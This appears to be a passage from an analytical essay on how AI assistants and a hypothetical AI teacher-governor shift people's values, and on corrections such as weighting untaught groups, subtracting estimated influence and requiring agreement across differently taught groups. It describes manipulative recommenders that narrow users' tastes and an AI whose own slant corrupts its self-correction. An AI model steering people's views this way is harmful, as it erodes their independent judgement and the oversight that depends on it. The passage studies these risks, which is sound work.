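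A person's values, V, change in four ways at each step. They drift slightly at random, and they move towards the average values of the person's friends. They also move towards E at a rate w, as the person learns from experience, and towards M, the assistant's picture of what the person values, at a rate α. The assistant updates M towards V at a rate λ, so its picture is always somewhat out of date.

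The main result follows from a short calculation that leaves out friends and random wandering. Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. After a while, V and M move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The assistant's picture moves by λ(V − M) at each step, so V − M = v/λ. The person's values move by w(E − V) − α(V − M), and setting this equal to v gives

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without any pull from the assistant, people trail the best values by v/w. At the simulations' standard settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles that gap. If α is 0.5, the gap is six times as large as it is with no pull. Any fixed α above zero leaves people worse off, and a larger α makes the gap wider.

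Sudden changes did more harm. After a very large jump in E, people with a weak pull (0.1) recovered quickly, while people with a strong one (0.5) kept their outdated views. They also kept using their assistants, which shared those views, because people in the model lose trust only when the assistant disagrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

In one extension, conditions also depend on what people think, because institutions, including an AI that governs by consultation, adapt to public opinion. If institutions follow opinion as fast as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. The assistants' pull at the standard settings cuts this from half to a third.

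The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull as a person's values fall further behind E, then return it to its usual strength once they have caught up. The assistant also updates its picture of the person faster during the change, so that the old picture doesn't pull them back afterwards. An AI that applied this to boxing would rely on the 40% in stable periods and stop relying on it when medicine or the sport changed.

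Whether this applies to an AI teacher depends on where the change in values comes from. In the main model, assistants only pull people back towards their own past. Apart from random wandering, all new movement starts with E, which the model assumes is right, so holding people back can only hurt them. If the brain scans account for the rise from 40% to 70%, the model fits, and an AI that insisted on the 40% would do harm. If the stories account for it, the old record protects people from the AI's influence.

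Tomašev and colleagues accept this limit, noting that stronger ties to past values could protect people against harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights, and that their model doesn't distinguish these from good ones. The model also has no births or deaths, so they consider it a reasonable approximation only within one generation. The remedy has a further problem in schools, because somebody has to judge how far behind people's values are. An AI that taught the pupils would probably judge those who share its slant to be up to date and their grandparents to be behind.

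A variant in the paper's appendix comes closer to an AI teacher, because each assistant also leans towards a fixed set of values that its developer chose. Suppose two groups have no contact, and their circumstances call for opposite values, +1 and −1. If the assistants give the developer's values, set at 0, as much weight as the user's, then at the standard settings the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them. The researchers leave the long-term effects of such central values as an open question.

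### Giving some people's answers more weight

The AI could also give more weight to living adults it never taught. If it weighted them and its former pupils equally as groups, support for the ban would be the average of 46% and 76%, or 61%. Each older person's answer would then count four times as much as a former pupil's, and the ban would still go ahead. For support to fall to half, each older person's answer would have to count 26 times as much as a former pupil's.

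There is a reasonable case for giving older adults' answers some extra weight if the AI is using the answers as evidence, because its pupils' answers all reflect its influence. Suppose its teaching has shifted its pupils' average opinion by 0.3 standard deviations, and nobody knows in which direction. Asking more pupils won't remove that shift. A random sample of only eleven people from a population without the shift would typically come about as close to the unshifted average. The older adults had shared influences too, such as national broadcasters, so their answers are not fully independent either, but the AI did not teach them.

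The case against giving the old extra weight is that a consultation also lets people decide how they will live. Most boxers are young, and an eighteen-year-old would live under the ban for sixty years, while the youngest person with extra weight is 66. The young did not choose their teacher, so they would lose influence because of a decision other people made. If moral views improve partly through new generations, extra weight for the old would slow that improvement. Extra weight would also be easy to abuse. Southern American states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting, and a rule that discounts answers according to how people were educated could serve the same purpose.

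The AI could count everyone equally when it decides and use the weighted figure only as a warning. If the two figures fell on opposite sides of 50%, it could postpone the decision and ask for a longer public debate. Here both figures are on the same side, so this approach would not disadvantage the young.

As Tomašev and colleagues report it, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. The same method could also be applied to a whole population. Equal weight on the past and present figures gives 55%. Adding the future is riskier, because the AI's forecast would include the effects of influence it has not yet had. If it expects 85% support in another thirty years, partly because it will be teaching the children, the average of the three figures rises to 65%.

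Older adults are also available to consult only for a limited time. Two years before the last of them dies, they make up 3% of adults, and giving them equal weight as a group would make each of their answers count 29 times. Once they have all died, the AI would need people who had learned from someone else, such as the communities schooled without AI.

### Subtracting the AI's influence

An AI could correct for its influence on its pupils if it knew what they would have thought without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with recommenders, the software that chooses what people see next on a video or news site.

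Researchers trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learned how tastes change. The model then predicted how users' tastes would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random, which stood in for having no recommender. The researchers penalised recommenders that moved users away from this prediction and from their original tastes.

Because the users were simulated, the researchers knew their true tastes and could check the predictions. The predictions were almost as good as those of a method that was given the rules by which tastes changed. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement drove users towards one narrow set of tastes. The penalised version kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been, but its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28.

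This is an encouraging proof of concept, but the method depends on varied records. Carroll and colleagues trained their 2022 model on data from users who had encountered a mixture of recommenders, and they expected real data to be similarly varied. If one AI has taught every child for sixty years, the records contain no pupils taught by anyone else, and a model trained on them would have to extrapolate to predict the effects of other teaching. Schools also have no obvious equivalent of a random recommender. An AI could choose Hanna's stories at random, but the stories in the library might still favour residences for the old.

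The AI can get the missing information from a comparison group. Suppose 52% of adults from communities schooled without AI want to ban boxing, compared with 76% of the AI's pupils. The AI subtracts the 24-point difference from its pupils' figure and leaves the older adults' answers unchanged. Total support is then 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 46%, or just under 51%, and the ban narrowly passes.

The result is so narrow that small errors in the comparison matter. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the general problem that models partly shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. The AI's views would reach the comparison communities through friends, films and messages, and might grow stronger on the way. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a loop in which a biased AI mediates what people write to one another and the bias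 increases as they form opinions together. If 5 of the 52 points came from the AI indirectly, the true figure for the communities is 47%, total support is also about 47%, and there is no ban.

Subtraction also removes whatever the pupils learned. Some of the 24 points may come from the AI explaining brain scans well, and an AI that aims at what people would want if they knew more should keep those. Giving adults in the comparison communities a few weekends with neurologists, boxers and trainers the AI hadn't chosen could separate learning from slant. If their support rose from 52% to 66%, 14 of the 24 points would look like learning and 10 like slant. Subtracting only the 10 would give total support of 62%.

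The AI could instead calculate what its pupils would have thought without its influence. A superintelligence might do that better than any survey, but nobody could tell whether it had. An AI that believes every well-informed person opposes boxing will count the stories it told about boxing as information and find almost no slant to correct for, so the same error will distort both its teaching and its correction. The AI would also have to define "without its influence". If that means a country that refused to build such an AI, that country would probably be more cautious in general, and might have banned boxing for that reason.

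Even the recommender experiment shows that an estimate can overrate the system it is about. The researchers combined engagement with closeness to the two reference sets of tastes in a single score. A manipulative recommender trained on the learned model scored 7.17 by that model but 3.36 by the users' true tastes. The model was still useful, because it ranked this recommender below the penalised version. The researchers could measure the overestimate only because they had the true tastes to compare it with. In a real country, that comparison has to come from people the AI did not teach.

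### Acting only where differently taught people agree

In the last correction, which makes no estimate, the AI asks groups taught by different teachers and acts only if most people in each group want it to. Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar rule for one person, under which an AI may influence her only if every version of her would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing. Suppose the AI asks the groups about the ban and about a milder rule that requires a doctor at every bout.

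| Group | Want to ban boxing | Want a doctor at every bout |
|---|---|---|
| Adults the AI taught | 76% | 96% |
| Older adults it never taught | 46% | 91% |
| Communities schooled without AI | 52% | 93% |

The AI requires the doctors and leaves boxing legal. It can be fairly confident about the doctors, because a slant in its own lessons can't easily explain why people who never had those lessons agree. It could still be wrong, since all three groups may have inherited the same mistake from older books and films.

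The rule harms the people whom a ban on boxing would have helped. If a ban would spare 200 boxers a year from lasting brain damage, and the older adults oppose it for the twelve years until the last of them dies, 2,400 boxers are injured in the meantime. If the AI was right about boxing, the rule has prevented it from acting on something its pupils had correctly understood.

Doing nothing also favours whichever law is already in place. If boxing had already been illegal when the AI took over, the AI would have asked each group whether to legalise it. Only the older adults would have said yes, so the ban would have stayed. Two countries with the same opinions would therefore keep different laws if they started with different ones.

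The rule also gives every group a veto, so the outcome can depend on how someone draws the groups. If each group independently has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, three groups will all support it about half the time, and ten groups only 11% of the time. Someone who wanted to block a change could ask for the pastor's congregation to count as a separate group. For many disputes, the rule may allow only inaction, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that in that case designers should ask whether to build the system at all. A less drastic option is to let the AI handle the doctors, while people debate the ban and settle it through a parliament that the AI doesn't run.
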